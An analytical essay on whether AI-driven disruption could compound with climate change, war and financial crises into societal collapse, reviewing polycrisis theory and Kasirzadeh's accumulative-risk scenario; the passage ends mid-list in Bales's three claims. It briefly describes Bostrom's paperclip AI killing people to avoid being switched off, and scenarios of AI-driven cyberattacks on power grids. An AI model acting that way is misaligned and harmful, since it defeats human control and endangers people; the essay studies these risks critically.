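# Could AI combine with climate change, financial crises and war to cause societal collapse?

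## What counts as compounding, and what counts as collapse?

AI, climate change, war, financial crises and pandemics could each do harm on a very large scale this century. Researchers have mostly studied these dangers one at a time, but *Global systemic risk*, by Lawrence, Shipman and colleagues, points out that they arise in one closely connected world and can interact. The question here is whether disruption caused by AI could combine with other crises to do more harm than the sum of their separate harms, and whether the result could be societal collapse. These are separate claims, one about interaction and one about size, because two pressures can interact and do little damage, and a single huge disaster can cause a society to collapse on its own.

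### Stress, trigger and crisis

*Global Systemic Stresses* (Lawrence, Shipman and Collins, 2025) uses a forest fire to introduce a model from the Cascade Institute, a Canadian research centre. Lightning strikes the forest every summer, but this time the forest burns because several dry seasons have left it full of fuel. The drought is a stress, a process lasting years or decades that reduces a system's resilience, which is its ability to absorb a shock and recover. The lightning is a trigger, an event lasting seconds to weeks that pushes a weakened system into crisis. Fire spreading from tree to tree is a cascade, a chain in which one failure causes the next. A forest so dense that any burning tree endangers all the others carries a systemic risk, the risk that a disturbance in one part spreads until the whole system stops working properly.

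The same terms apply to the systems people depend on. Lawrence and colleagues count nine global ones: climate, ecology, food, energy, the economy, infrastructure, health, national government and social order, and relations between states.

Researchers often draw the model as a ball in a basin. The ball's position represents the system's current state. Small disturbances constantly push the ball, and the sides of the basin roll it back. The sides represent feedback loops, chains of cause and effect that return to their starting point. These loops dampen the original change. For example, when a harvest fails, prices rise, farmers elsewhere plant more, and prices fall again. A stress makes the basin shallower, so a push that was once harmless now carries the ball over the rim. The rim is a tipping point, a threshold past which a small further push moves the system into a different state, and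 the change is hard to reverse. Beyond the rim, feedback loops strengthen the change instead, as when falling prices lead investors to sell, which pushes prices down further.

In this picture, a crisis is the time the ball spends outside any basin. It ends when the ball rolls back or settles somewhere new. In the Covid-19 crisis, the ball rolled back, according to Lawrence and colleagues. The trigger was the virus's jump to humans and its early spread. The stresses were growing contact between people and wild animals, fast global transport and hospitals in poor condition. Health systems then went back roughly to where they had been, but the basin was shallower because staff were exhausted and false beliefs about vaccines had grown.

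The picture is limited because it reduces many variables to one dimension, and the height of the rim often becomes clear only after the ball has crossed it. It also makes it easy to treat triggers as interchangeable. Lawrence and colleagues argue that while stresses keep worsening, a trigger is almost certain to come along, and they criticise Canadian leaders who blamed the record fires of 2023 on lightning and campfires alone. That seems right for forests, because sparks are common, but it is less convincing for pandemics. A virus that spread poorly might well have died out in 2020, even with the same airports and hospitals.

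### What "AI-driven disruption" covers

Disruption from AI comes in three forms. In misuse, people use AI to do harm, such as breaking into a power company's computers. In an accident, an AI system fails or acts in a way that its developers and operators did not intend. The third form results from wide adoption. Nobody means harm and nothing malfunctions, but many individually sensible decisions to use AI add up to changes that nobody chose, such as workers losing their jobs, data centres drawing more electricity, and thousands of firms coming to rely on the same few models.

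This last form fits the definition of a stress, and Lawrence and colleagues list the spread of AI among their fourteen global stresses, citing labour displacement, cybersecurity threats, misinformation, demand for resources and arms races. Two of the general weaknesses they describe are also relevant. The first is homogenisation, as when a field sown with a single crop may resist most pests and then lose everything to one. The second is concentration, where a shock to one large hub disables the whole network. Misuse and accidents look more like triggers, but the match is loose, because a steady flow of AI-generated falsehoods is misuse and does its damage over years.

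AI can therefore contribute to a compound crisis as either the trigger or the underlying weakness. An AI accident might set off a crisis in a financial system that debt has already weakened, or AI might erode a government's ability to act before a crop failure or a border war arrives. Both cases differ from the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, in which many smaller harms from AI could themselves wear down resilience until a trigger causes unrecoverable collapse. Evidence that AI harms add to one another is not yet evidence that they interact with climate change or war.

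### Crises that coincide, share a cause, or cause one another

Two crises may occur together for three reasons, which people who speak of a "perfect storm" tend to confuse. The crises may coincide by chance, like an earthquake in one country and a banking panic in another. They may share a cause, as when Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine and the sanctions that followed disrupted both energy and food markets. Or one may cause the other, sometimes in both directions, as when a pandemic overwhelms hospitals and the infection then spreads further as a result.

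Timing alone doesn't show whether one crisis caused another or both had the same cause. The World Economic Forum, which runs the yearly Davos meeting, has published maps of global risks since 2007. The maps join risks that survey respondents associate with one another, but the lines don't show which risks cause which. Knowing the cause matters because cutting the link between two systems helps if problems spread through it, but does nothing if the same drought is harming both.

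A polycrisis, in the stricter academic sense, is a set of causally entangled crises in several global systems, whose joint harm differs from, and usually exceeds, the sum of their separate harms. It is already under way and involves several systems, whereas a systemic risk is a potential and may concern only one. *Terre-Patrie* (1993), by the French sociologist Edgar Morin and Anne Brigitte Kern, introduced the word and argued that the most vital problem of the day was how the world's problems were connected. Mark Swilling, who studies sustainability, took the word up in the 2010s, and Jean-Claude Juncker, then President of the European Commission, used it for the migration, financial and Brexit crises that Europe faced at once. In 2022 the Columbia University historian Adam Tooze and researchers at the Cascade Institute applied it to the pandemic, the war in Ukraine and climate change, and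 in January 2023 it became fashionable at Davos.

The word "polycrisis" quickly drew criticism. The political scientist Daniel Drezner treated it as a buzzword. Others answered that intersecting crises are nothing new, or that countries in the global South had lived with them for decades without people at Davos seeing a need to name them. The historical objection is partly right, since the oil shocks of the 1970s and the financial crisis of 2008, which overlapped with a jump in food prices, both arguably qualify. This weakens the claim that polycrises are new, but the concept is still usable if it refers to entangled crises rather than just a bad year.

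### Compounding as an inequality

Let H stand for harm, measured against a world in which neither crisis happens and in a single unit such as deaths. Crises A and B compound when

H(A and B) > H(A alone) + H(B alone).

If the two sides are equal, the harms simply add. If the left side is smaller, one crisis reduces the harm from the other. For example, a factory already shut by a flood loses no further output when the power fails.

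The inequality does not require that A cause B. *Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022), a research agenda on worst-case climate change, gives the example of a cyclone that destroys the electricity supply shortly before a deadly heat wave. The cyclone does not cause the heat wave, but it leaves people without cooling, so more of them die than the two events would have killed separately. Causation also does not guarantee compounding. If a war causes a famine, the harm from the war alone has to be estimated as if no famine had followed. Otherwise the famine deaths are counted in both the war's separate toll and the combined toll.

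Epidemiologists have tested the inequality on hot days and polluted days in California. *Does socioeconomic and environmental burden affect vulnerability to extreme air pollution* (Azzouz, Hasan and colleagues, 2024) describes the design, which compares the day each person died with other days in the same month that fell on the same weekday. Each day is classed as having extreme heat only, extreme fine-particle pollution only, both or neither. According to *Non optimal temperatures and chronic cardiovascular diseases*, a 2026 review, deaths rose by 6.1% on days of extreme heat only, by 5.0% on days of extreme pollution only and by 21.0% on days with both. The separate effects sum to 11.1%, which leaves 9.9 percentage points for the interaction.

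That large effect needs qualifying. The 21% rise applies to the most extreme 1% of days; the joint rise for the top 10% was 4%, according to The Conversation's *Extreme heat and air pollution can be deadly*. The estimate for deaths from respiratory disease was 38%, but Healio (2022) gives a confidence interval from −12.5% to 117.7%, which includes no effect. *Joint Effects of Wildfire Smoke and Extreme Heat on Hospitalizations in California* attributed about 8% of respiratory cases to the interaction of smoke and heat, but generally found no interaction for all natural causes combined. *Interactive effects between extreme temperatures and PM2.5 on cause-specific mortality* (Castro, Healy and colleagues, 2024) examined about six million deaths in thirteen American states, starting from the premise that the extent and robustness of the interaction were still unclear.

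Azzouz and colleagues also tested whether these extremes interact with poverty, as many people would expect. Neighbourhoods with heavier social and environmental burdens had extreme pollution on 12% of days, compared with 6% in the others. But across 1.5 million deaths, they found no consistent sign that an extreme day raised the risk of death more in the burdened neighbourhoods. Residents there faced more extreme days, but each was about as dangerous as elsewhere, so the extra harm was additive rather than compounding. Discussions of global risk often fail to separate the two.

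The California data cover thousands of days and include a death count, and each day can be clearly classified as having one hazard, the other, both or neither. Nobody has comparable data for AI and war, or for AI and financial panic. Claims that these compound each other have to rest on mechanisms, models and a few past episodes, so they deserve less confidence than the heat figures, which are themselves uncertain.

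### From crisis to existential catastrophe

The word "collapse" covers outcomes of very different sizes. The smallest is a crisis, a sudden event or series of events that seriously harms many people in a fairly short time, such as Covid-19 or the 2008 financial crisis.

A global catastrophe is far worse. Researchers commonly set the threshold at the death of between 10% and 25% of humanity, which today means roughly 800 million to two billion people. Kemp and colleagues call a 10% loss "decimation" and reserve "catastrophic" for 25%, in both cases together with severe disruption of critical systems such as food. Only the lower figure has a precedent, and they concede that the numbers are partly arbitrary. The precedent is presumably something like the Black Death, which may have killed a third of Europe and a tenth of humanity, according to Wikipedia's *Global catastrophic risk*.

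Societal collapse means a rapid, lasting and large loss of a society's population, institutions and economic complexity. Scholars disagree about which loss is essential. Kemp and colleagues treat political fragmentation or state failure as central. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* instead defines collapse as a steep decline in a society's capacity to provide essentials such as food, housing and security. The choice of definition affects which cases count as collapse. A federation that splits into five countries has fragmented politically, but it has not collapsed in the second sense if all five still provide these essentials.

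Collapse is also not always more severe than a global catastrophe. England and France were still kingdoms after the Black Death, and a small state can disintegrate without noticeably changing the world's death rate. Only the collapse of most societies at once would clearly be more severe.

The most severe outcome is existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2013 definition, as *Extinction of the human species* presents it, includes a collapse that people survive but never recover from. "Potential" is hard to define, and Greaves surveys several competing definitions in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*. Kemp and colleagues call the usual definition of existential catastrophe deeply ambiguous and prefer to use death tolls.

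An argument that reaches one of these levels does not carry over to the next, because something different has to fail each time. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, describe three layers of defence. Prevention stops a disaster from starting, response stops it from growing to a global scale, and resilience keeps a global catastrophe from reaching everyone. Each layer, they argue, blocks most risks. The probability of extinction is then a product:

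P(extinction) = P(disaster starts) × P(it becomes global, given that it starts) × P(it reaches everyone, given that it is global).

If each factor were one in ten, for illustration, their product would be one in a thousand. Someone who shows that AI makes banking crises more likely has raised the estimate of the first factor but has not addressed the other two. An argument for unrecoverable collapse must also explain why the survivors could not rebuild. Kemp and colleagues suggest one possible reason, which they call latent risk. A changed climate that people could manage in stable times might prevent recovery after a nuclear war.

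The same formula shows why people who accept all of this still worry about compounding. The layers may not fail independently. If one stress weakened prevention, response and resilience together, doubling each factor to one in five, the product would rise eightfold, to eight in a thousand. If AI were that stress, it would be a risk factor, something that makes a catastrophe more likely or harder to respond to without being the catastrophe itself. But the eightfold rise depends on AI weakening all three layers, and each of those effects needs its own evidence.

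## How does a crisis in one system spread to others?

One stress can weaken prevention, response and resilience together only if its effects spread from system to system. Michael Lawrence and Thomas Homer-Dixon of the Cascade Institute, with several co-authors, developed a framework for tracing what carries a crisis, which networks the carriers move through, and how events in one system change conditions in another. The framework has no equations for cascades and can't be used by itself to make predictions. It is useful because anyone who uses it to claim that two crises are connected has to name the connection, which others can then check.

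### Carriers and routes

A crisis can spread from one system to another through energy, matter, information or living things. A hurricane involves all four. Its wind carries energy, its floodwater is matter, disease organisms multiply in the standing water, and a false report that a dam has burst may send people fleeing onto flooded roads. Information is the broadest category, since it includes money, laws, news and software. Interrupting these flows can also do harm, as when gas stops reaching homes in January.

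The carriers of a crisis move through shipping lanes, flights, pipelines, power grids, payment systems and data cables, as well as natural routes such as the atmosphere. Traffic has grown, with ports handling almost 800 million twenty-foot container units in 2020, more than three times the figure for 2000. The yearly value of world trade in goods rose twelvefold between 1980 and 2022, to nearly $25 trillion, but these figures are not adjusted for inflation, so the real increase was smaller.

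What carries a crisis from one system to another affects both how fast it spreads and what might stop it. A grain ship takes weeks to cross an ocean, while a payment order or a faulty software update crosses the world in seconds. Closing an airport can slow the spread of a virus but won't stop prices from rising.

### Common stresses, domino effects and feedback

Ecologists compared thirty kinds of abrupt change in ecosystems and found three main patterns in how these changes are connected. Researchers at the Cascade Institute apply the same patterns to human systems.

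A common stress is a slow process that weakens several systems. As a population ages, for example, hospitals treat more patients while fewer workers pay the taxes that fund them. Hospitals and public finances can then become fragile in the same decade, even if neither has harmed the other.

In a domino effect, a crisis in one system worsens a stress in another or supplies the trigger for a crisis there. Covid-19 did both to national economies. It deepened inequality, a slow-moving stress, and governments' emergency spending helped set off inflation, a fast-moving trigger. Sometimes a stress in one system supplies a trigger in another without first causing a crisis in its own. For example, warming disrupts habitats and brings people into contact with unfamiliar animals, and one such contact may start a pandemic.

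Feedback occurs when a change in one system affects a second system, which then affects the first. For example, economic turmoil creates grievances that help nationalist leaders win power. Those leaders loosen their country's ties to the world economy, which usually worsens the turmoil, and they blame foreigners for the result. Researchers at the Cascade Institute believe this loop has operated in Venezuela, Turkey, Zimbabwe and other countries. They also describe a longer loop, in which nationalist governments cooperate less on climate change, extreme weather drives more people to migrate, and voters in the receiving countries turn to nationalists. This longer loop is more speculative because it depends on every link holding, and it is uncertain how much weather drives migration across borders.

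### Why dense, uniform systems fail abruptly

Some systems decline gradually under pressure, while others seem healthy until they fail all at once. Sudden failure is more likely when a system's parts are densely connected and similar to each other. In a simplified power grid, for example, ten stations each serve a district that needs 80 megawatts, and each can produce 100. If the stations are not connected, losing three leaves three districts dark. Connecting them with cables lets the others make up for a lost station. After one failure the remaining nine produce about 89 megawatts each, and after two the remaining eight produce exactly 100. Nobody has lost power, so the grid still seems healthy, but it has no spare capacity. After a third failure, the remaining seven would each have to produce 114 megawatts, more than any of them can. All ten districts go dark unless the operators quickly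 cut some customers off.

If all ten power stations are alike, three are more likely to fail together. For example, if they all take their cooling water from rivers, one heatwave can shut down several in an afternoon. If they use a mix of hydro, wind, gas and nuclear power, the same heatwave may stop only one, and the others can make up the lost power.

Lawrence and colleagues find both properties in the world's food supply. Rice, maize and wheat provide 60% of the calories people eat, and about 85% of countries have low or marginal self-sufficiency in food, so they depend on trade along a small number of long-distance routes. Before the financial crisis of 2007–2009, banks likewise held similar assets and were closely tied to one another. Linking two networks can add a further weakness even if each is sturdy alone, and Lawrence and colleagues cite the blackout that spread across Italy in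 September 2003 as an example. Connections can also protect people, because a country whose harvest fails needs to import food.

### Covid-19, Ukraine and the weather, 2020–2023

All three patterns appear in the events of 2020–2023. In 2020 the pandemic shrank the world economy by about 3%. Governments borrowed heavily to support households and firms, and public debt rose from about 84% of a year's world output to nearly 100%, according to the International Monetary Fund. When lockdowns eased, demand recovered faster than supply, and shipping costs soared. Drought added to the pressure in 2021, cutting Canada's wheat harvest by nearly 40%. The UN Food and Agriculture Organization's food price index, which sets the average for 2014–2016 at 100, rose from 98 in 2020 to 126 in 2021.

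Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. The two countries had supplied more than a quarter of the world's wheat exports, and fighting closed Ukraine's Black Sea ports for months. The food price index reached about 160 in March. Russia also cut its gas deliveries to Europe. The benchmark gas price there had been around €20 per megawatt-hour in early 2021, and it briefly passed €300 in August 2022. Manufacturers make nitrogen fertiliser from natural gas, so the energy crisis also raised the cost of growing food.

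Then a heatwave damaged India's wheat crop, and in May the government banned most wheat exports, just when importers were looking to replace Ukrainian grain. This is probably the episode's clearest candidate for compounding, because the ban would have mattered less if Ukraine's ports had been open. However, no one can observe what would have happened with only the ban or only the port closures.

The crisis then spread to debt. World consumer prices rose by almost 9% in 2022, compared with about 3% in 2020. Central banks responded by raising interest rates, and the American rate went from near zero in March 2022 to above 5% by mid-2023. That made borrowing more expensive for poor countries that had already borrowed to get through the pandemic. More than three billion people now live in countries that spend more on debt interest than on education or health, according to Lawrence and colleagues.

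Sri Lanka experienced most of these effects together. The pandemic kept tourists away, and fuel and food became more expensive. The country stopped paying its foreign debts in April 2022, and protesters drove out its president in July. Its government had also cut taxes in 2019 and banned imports of synthetic fertiliser in 2021, and the ban damaged the rice harvest. These decisions had already weakened the country, so the global shocks were only partly to blame for the crisis.

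Most of the rise in food prices also came before the invasion could have had much effect. The price index had already reached about 141 in February 2022, roughly two thirds of the way through its rise from 98 to 160. In Resilience's *Whose Polycrisis?* (2023), the development researcher Farwa Sial also notes that food prices were rising before the war, and she blames international banks for speculating in food. Drought, transport costs and recovering demand would also explain an early rise, so the timing suggests that the war was not the only cause but does not show that speculators were responsible.

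Some of the interactions reduced the harm. Drezner (2023), in *Are we headed toward a "polycrisis"?*, gives two examples. China's long lockdowns held down its demand for goods, which helped restrain inflation elsewhere. An unusually warm winter, to which climate change probably contributed, reduced Europe's need for the gas that Russia was withholding. The Chinese example is weaker, because lockdowns also closed factories and delayed exports, which pushes prices up. Inflation had a mixed effect on debt. It led to higher interest rates, but it also raised the money value of world output, and public debt fell back to about 92% of that output by the end of 2022. The food price index averaged about 124 in 2023, well below its peak but still far above its 2020 level.

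### Where AI appears on the maps

AI played no noticeable part in the crises of 2020–2023. But the spread of AI is one of the 14 stresses that Lawrence and colleagues drew from a survey of published risk reports, and they trace it through six of their nine global systems.

The stress starts in infrastructure, where operators are automating hospitals, power supplies and supply chains with software whose workings are hard to inspect. In the economy, AI may displace workers and make finance more connected and harder to understand. Between states, an arms race creates pressure to take fewer precautions, and new capabilities let small groups cause large disruptions. AI also affects national government and social order, since people use it to produce convincing falsehoods and governments can use it for surveillance. Data centres' demand for energy may grow by 160% by 2030, and they need cooling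 water that farmers might otherwise use to grow food.

The evidence for these links varies widely. Lawrence and colleagues cite two figures on jobs. In a 2023 survey, 2,778 AI experts gave a combined 50% chance that by 2047 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. The International Labour Organization estimates that one in four people work in occupations now exposed to displacement. Neither figure measures jobs already lost. The food link looks like the weakest of the six. Farming accounts for about 70% of the fresh water that people withdraw worldwide, so data centres are likely to cause shortages only in particular dry places.

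Six systems is also the highest count for any of the 14 stresses, and AI shares it with climate heating, changes in energy supply, and ideological polarisation. Lawrence and colleagues state that their counts measure breadth and not severity, so the tie does not show that AI is as dangerous as climate change. The counts also depend partly on how effects are classified. In their AI entry, they mention that data centres might more than double their carbon emissions, but they list this under energy, so climate is not among the six, though someone else could reasonably count it as a seventh.

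The list cannot show AI easing a crisis, because a stress is harmful by definition. Research on "Anthropocene traps" allows more scope for benefits. In biology, an evolutionary trap is a behaviour that once helped an animal but harms it when its surroundings change. Newly hatched sea turtles, for example, crawl towards the brightest horizon, which used to be the sea but may now be a hotel. *Evolution of the polycrisis* (Søgaard Jørgensen, 2023) extends the idea to humanity and describes 14 traps, including pursuing growth for its own sake, thinking only of the short term, and building infrastructure that locks in old habits. Participants in the paper's mapping exercise judged that 12 of the 14 could already be at an advanced stage, with a high risk of changes that are hard to reverse.

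*Artificial Intelligence in the polycrisis*, a preprint, applies these traps to AI. It finds that AI intensifies the pursuit of growth, infrastructure lock-in, arms races and people's disconnection from the living world, but may also help by improving efficiency, information gathering and ecological research. The preprint attributes these mixed effects to the institutions, economic structures and values in which AI is embedded. That seems plausible for efficiency in particular, because a firm that uses AI to save fuel can either burn less or spend the savings on expansion.

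Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Preparing for a future of interconnected shocks* describes existing software that extracted information about the effects of droughts from German newspaper articles from 2000 to 2021, and a method for choosing where to place temperature sensors. These tools improve records of past shocks and help detect new ones. Whether they reduce harm depends on what governments do with the information.

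### The strength and sign of a link

A map of crises usually consists of boxes joined by arrows. Each arrow stands for a claim that one thing affects another, but a typical map doesn't show how large the effect is, and often doesn't show whether it is harmful or helpful. On the Cascade Institute's map of the 2020s, many arrows lead from the pandemic and many lead to inflation. Counting arrows helps in deciding where to look first, but a single strong effect may matter more than many weak ones.

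How dangerous a feedback loop is depends on the strength of its links, which the map doesn't show. In one loop, economic turmoil leads to nationalist government, then to trade barriers, and back to turmoil. Suppose, for illustration only, that each of the three links passes on 80% of the change that reaches it. A shock of 10 units comes back as about 5, then 2.6, then 1.3. The total harm approaches about 20 units, twice the original shock, and the loop dies out. If each link instead passed on 110%, every round would be bigger than the one before, and the harm would grow until something outside the loop stopped it.

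Whether a link is positive or negative matters just as much for AI. One AI system may forecast a flood two days ahead while another fills social media with false evacuation notices. Both would appear on the map as an arrow from AI to disaster response. The World Economic Forum's risk maps similarly leave out cases where one risk makes another less likely. Replacing such arrows with estimates would require data on how much one system changes when another does, and how long the change takes. Researchers do not yet have these data for most of the links from AI.

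### The dispute over the word

These gaps explain part of the hostility to the term "polycrisis". A month before the term became fashionable at Davos, Lawrence (2022), in *'Polycrisis' may be a buzzword*, called it more accurate than "permacrisis", the Collins Dictionary's word of the year for 2022, because it describes how crises interact. But he accepted that its meaning needs more careful thought. At Davos, the historian Niall Ferguson dismissed it as "just history happening". The columnist Andreas Kluth also objected that intersecting crises are nothing new. Drezner points to the years after 1914, when troop movements and censorship helped influenza to spread, and the war and the epidemic together weakened the order that followed. Lawrence and his co-authors later replied that today's polycrisis differs from earlier ones because the world is far more connected and people are pushing the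 climate and ecosystems much further from their earlier state. Whether or not today's polycrisis is new, Drezner's example is evidence for the claim that matters here, that a war and a pandemic can make each other worse.

Drezner also calls some of the reasoning neo-Malthusian, after Thomas Malthus, who predicted that population would outrun the food supply. Homer-Dixon argued for decades that scarce resources would lead to more violence between countries, but Drezner writes that researchers have found little support for this. Lawrence, Homer-Dixon and their co-authors reply that he misrepresents them, because they do not treat population growth and resource depletion as central. Their reply is mostly fair, since many of their feedback loops involve nationalism. But one loop leads from extreme weather to conflict over water and food. It closely resembles Homer-Dixon's older claim, and the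 same lack of evidence counts against it.

A more serious disagreement is about whether crises usually make one another worse. The Cascade Institute's *Why so much is going wrong at the same time* summarises the critics as trusting in counterbalancing forces such as market prices. Drezner observes that by early 2023 the shortages of computer chips and container ships had turned into gluts. He also argues that if these systems are too complex to predict, nobody can presume that a crisis in one will harm the rest. The Cascade Institute's researchers concede that one crisis may dampen another, but think harmful interaction more likely. Drezner is right that this is an assumption, but his own examples show only that the effect can go either way. Harmful links seem to have been more numerous in 2020–2023, though that is a single episode, and people listed the links after the damage was done.

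Critics on the left object instead that the word "polycrisis" hides who is responsible. Sial, in her essay for Resilience, asks who the "poly-perpetrators" are, since describing systems as entangled makes it seem that nobody decided anything. She thinks this suits the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund, which can present poverty as too complex for political solutions and go on lending. Palley (2026), in *Capitalism and the Polycrisis*, argues that the fault lies in a "bad barrel", an economic system that produces crises, rather than in "bad apples", a run of unrelated misfortunes.

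Lawrence and his colleagues do consider economic power. They write that free-market policies made the world economy more uniform and excessively connected, and they describe how a few multinational companies influence food prices and oppose less industrial ways of farming. *Capitalism, complexity, and polycrisis* suggests that the Marxist and polycrisis approaches could complement each other. That may work in theory, but the two can still lead to different policies. For example, limits on speculation would lower the price of wheat if banks' speculation had driven it up, but countries would need larger grain reserves if the cause was drought and closed ports.

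## Could harms from AI add up to a collapse by themselves?

Lawrence and colleagues treat AI as one stress among fourteen. Other researchers have asked whether harms from AI could combine to cause a catastrophe with little contribution from drought, debt or disease. Their arguments are detailed, but most address this narrower question rather than whether AI makes other global crises worse.

### AI as a risk factor

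In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) argue that existing AI may be a risk factor for catastrophes from familiar sources, such as nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. They do not claim that it could destroy humanity. They wrote before the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, so many of their examples involve surveillance tools and recommender systems, the software that chooses which posts or videos people see.

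One proposed causal pathway runs from recommender systems to pandemics. Social media companies earn money from advertising, so they design these systems to keep people on the site. The systems promote posts that make people angry because those posts hold their attention. Users also see more of what they already agree with, and they become more polarised. Polarised users spread more false stories, and governments that run disinformation campaigns exploit and deepen these divisions. When a dangerous new virus appears, fewer people trust the officials who ask them to isolate or accept a vaccine, so more people die. If the virus were much deadlier than the one that causes Covid-19, this loss of cooperation might turn a pandemic into an existential catastrophe.

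Some evidence supports the early steps, including the spread of anti-vaccine conspiracy theories on social media during Covid-19. But Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen do not estimate how many people refused a vaccine because of a recommender system rather than a relative or a politician. The last step is the weakest, because a pandemic that kills more people is still far from causing extinction or permanent collapse. If the probability of such an outcome is tiny, it would still be tiny after doubling.

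Another pathway begins with an AI arms race, which raises tension between powerful countries and makes them more likely to use nuclear or biological weapons. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen count tension between states as a factor in five of the six sources of existential risk they consider. They think it deserves particular attention, but they call such conclusions highly uncertain. Their diagram includes cyberattacks only because they worsen relations between states. They hardly cover AI's benefits because they were not trying to work out its net effect.

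### Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis

In both of those pathways, the final cause of collapse is a virus or a weapon, dangers that existed before AI. Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis makes the bolder claim that AI's own harms are the main cause.

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts accumulative risk with the more familiar idea of a sudden catastrophe, which it calls "decisive". In Bostrom's best-known example of a decisive risk, people ask a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any human, to make as many paperclips as possible. It kills everyone because people might switch it off and because their bodies contain useful material. Here a single AI causes the harm, its influence reaches nearly every part of society, and nothing restrains it. In the accumulative case, many different AI systems each cause harm in their own part of society. People partly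 recover from each disruption, but the disruptions worsen one another and society grows more fragile, until a trigger causes an irreversible collapse. The paper compares this to greenhouse gas emissions, which seem minor individually but add up to a serious problem.

Kasirzadeh traces the harms through three subsystems of society:

- **Economic.** AI takes over routine office work, and the gains go mostly to people who already have the money and skills to adapt. Automated trading carries disturbances into financial markets.
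- **Political.** Campaigners use AI to target voters with false claims. Governments increase surveillance, citizens resist, and governments respond with more surveillance, which weakens democracy.
- **Military.** Armed forces and intelligence agencies adopt AI, which changes the balance of power between countries and influences what kinds of AI they develop next.

Each subsystem affects the others. For example, government funding shapes which AI systems companies build, and the jobs those companies automate change what voters want from their government.

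Kasirzadeh illustrates how this could end in catastrophe with a thought experiment set in 2040, called "the perfect storm MISTER" after Manipulation, Insecurity threats, Surveillance and erosion of Trust, Economic destabilisation, and Rights infringement. In this scenario, fake videos and personalised propaganda have made sensible public debate nearly impossible. Criminals break into household devices and use them to attack power grids. Small laboratories use AI to develop deadly pathogens. Democracies as well as dictatorships watch their citizens closely, and people censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. The world economy has split into an American-led bloc and a Chinese-led one.

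Then the collapse begins:

1. An AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once, and billions of people lose electricity.
2. Essential services stop. Financial markets, which AI had already made unstable, crash.
3. People protest and riot as the systems they rely on fail.
4. Years of disinformation have left people suspicious of one another, and this hinders attempts to restore order.
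5. Small faults in AI systems become serious under the strain and disrupt hospitals and communications.
6. Governments are too busy with their own emergencies to work together. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and society may never recover.

The figures in MISTER are part of the story, not forecasts. The story illustrates how the same blackout would do more damage in a society that is already unequal and distrustful. Kasirzadeh argues that once society is fragile enough, even a modest shock could bring it down, but the story's trigger is too large to test this hypothesis. A simultaneous blackout on three continents might cause a global disaster even in a healthy society. A better test would use a shock that people could survive in 2025 but not in 2040.

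Some of the background harms also play no part in the collapse. For example, small laboratories can make deadly pathogens, but nobody releases one. Listing more harms makes the world of 2040 seem more dangerous, but the argument for collapse depends on the links between them.

### Would the survivors recover?

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or failing to recover. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected than any past civilisation, so a local failure can quickly become global, as Covid-19 did. That may explain how a collapse would reach every country, but not why the survivors could never rebuild. Covid-19 is also an awkward example, because the world economy and everyday life largely recovered from it.

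She could have given a stronger reply. When a past society collapsed, it usually had neighbours who could trade with the survivors, take in refugees and preserve useful knowledge. If every society collapsed at once, nobody would be left to do this, which would slow recovery but not prevent it. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, use Kasirzadeh's distinction to organise their account of AI's systemic risks, yet in a footnote they call an unrecoverable collapse possible but extremely improbable.

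This is the weakest step in her argument. A collapse would probably be permanent only if something kept hindering the survivors, such as a badly damaged climate or the effects of a nuclear war. MISTER ends in larger wars, but Kasirzadeh doesn't say they become nuclear. Her hypothesis therefore seems more convincing if AI's harms combine with other global dangers than if they act alone. She also mentions a weaker version, in which the harms accumulate into a catastrophe that humanity might recover from. The historical objection has much less force against that version.

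### Is the model too complex to use?

Kasirzadeh also considers the practical objection that the model may not help anyone prevent a catastrophe if nobody can track how thousands of small disruptions add up. She replies that the model's complexity is an advantage, because regulators who take interactions seriously can look for early warning signs and dangerous thresholds. They would miss these if they thought only about scenarios like the paperclip maximizer.

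The reply is right that a danger can be real and still be complicated, but it gives regulators little they can use yet. Kasirzadeh leaves where the thresholds lie to later research and proposes computer simulations to develop and test her hypothesis. Her sketch of how the harms accumulate has no timescale and allows for temporary recoveries, so a few good years would not count against it. It is therefore hard to know what evidence could show that the hypothesis is wrong.

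Kasirzadeh concludes that there is no inherent reason to think the accumulative hypothesis is less plausible than the decisive one. Even if that is true, both could be improbable.

In *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025), the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh suggests one way to make the idea more practical. She responds to Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, who start by assuming that powerful AI will destroy humanity and then ask what could prevent it. AI might hit a technical limit before it becomes powerful enough, or a serious accident might persuade the public to support a ban.

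Vredenburgh argues that neither a halt in AI progress nor a warning accident would reliably protect people from accumulative risk. Even if AI stopped improving, it could still weaken institutions if people used it everywhere without suitable safeguards. There might also be no warning accident, because a system can absorb shocks until it suddenly fails. Her example is the banking system before the financial crisis. Deregulation allowed banks to keep less cash in reserve, but a bank that ran short could borrow from another, so these early shortages did not lead to stricter rules. Central banks now run stress tests to estimate how banks would cope with a sudden shock, and Vredenburgh wants researchers to develop similar tests of how vulnerable society is to AI.

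She also explains why a cautious government might still let the danger grow. Suppose it considers each new use of AI separately, and approves each one because it offers a clear benefit and adds very little risk. After hundreds of these approvals, the total risk may be large. A government that considered all the uses together might reject them. The precautionary principle, which advises against policies that might cause very serious harm, doesn't settle whether to assess the uses separately or together.

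The comparison with banking has limits. Regulators can measure a bank's cash, but nobody has a comparable measure of a society's resilience. The financial crisis is also a good model for hidden fragility but a poor one for permanent collapse, because the world recovered from it. Vredenburgh adopts Kasirzadeh's distinction without offering new evidence that AI's harms are accumulating.

### Bales's three claims

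Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, makes a similar argument in a form that is easier to check, because he divides it into three claims:

- **Harms.** AI will cause several distinct kinds of harm.
- **Interaction.** These harms will affect one another, and the total will be much worse than the sum of the harms acting separately.
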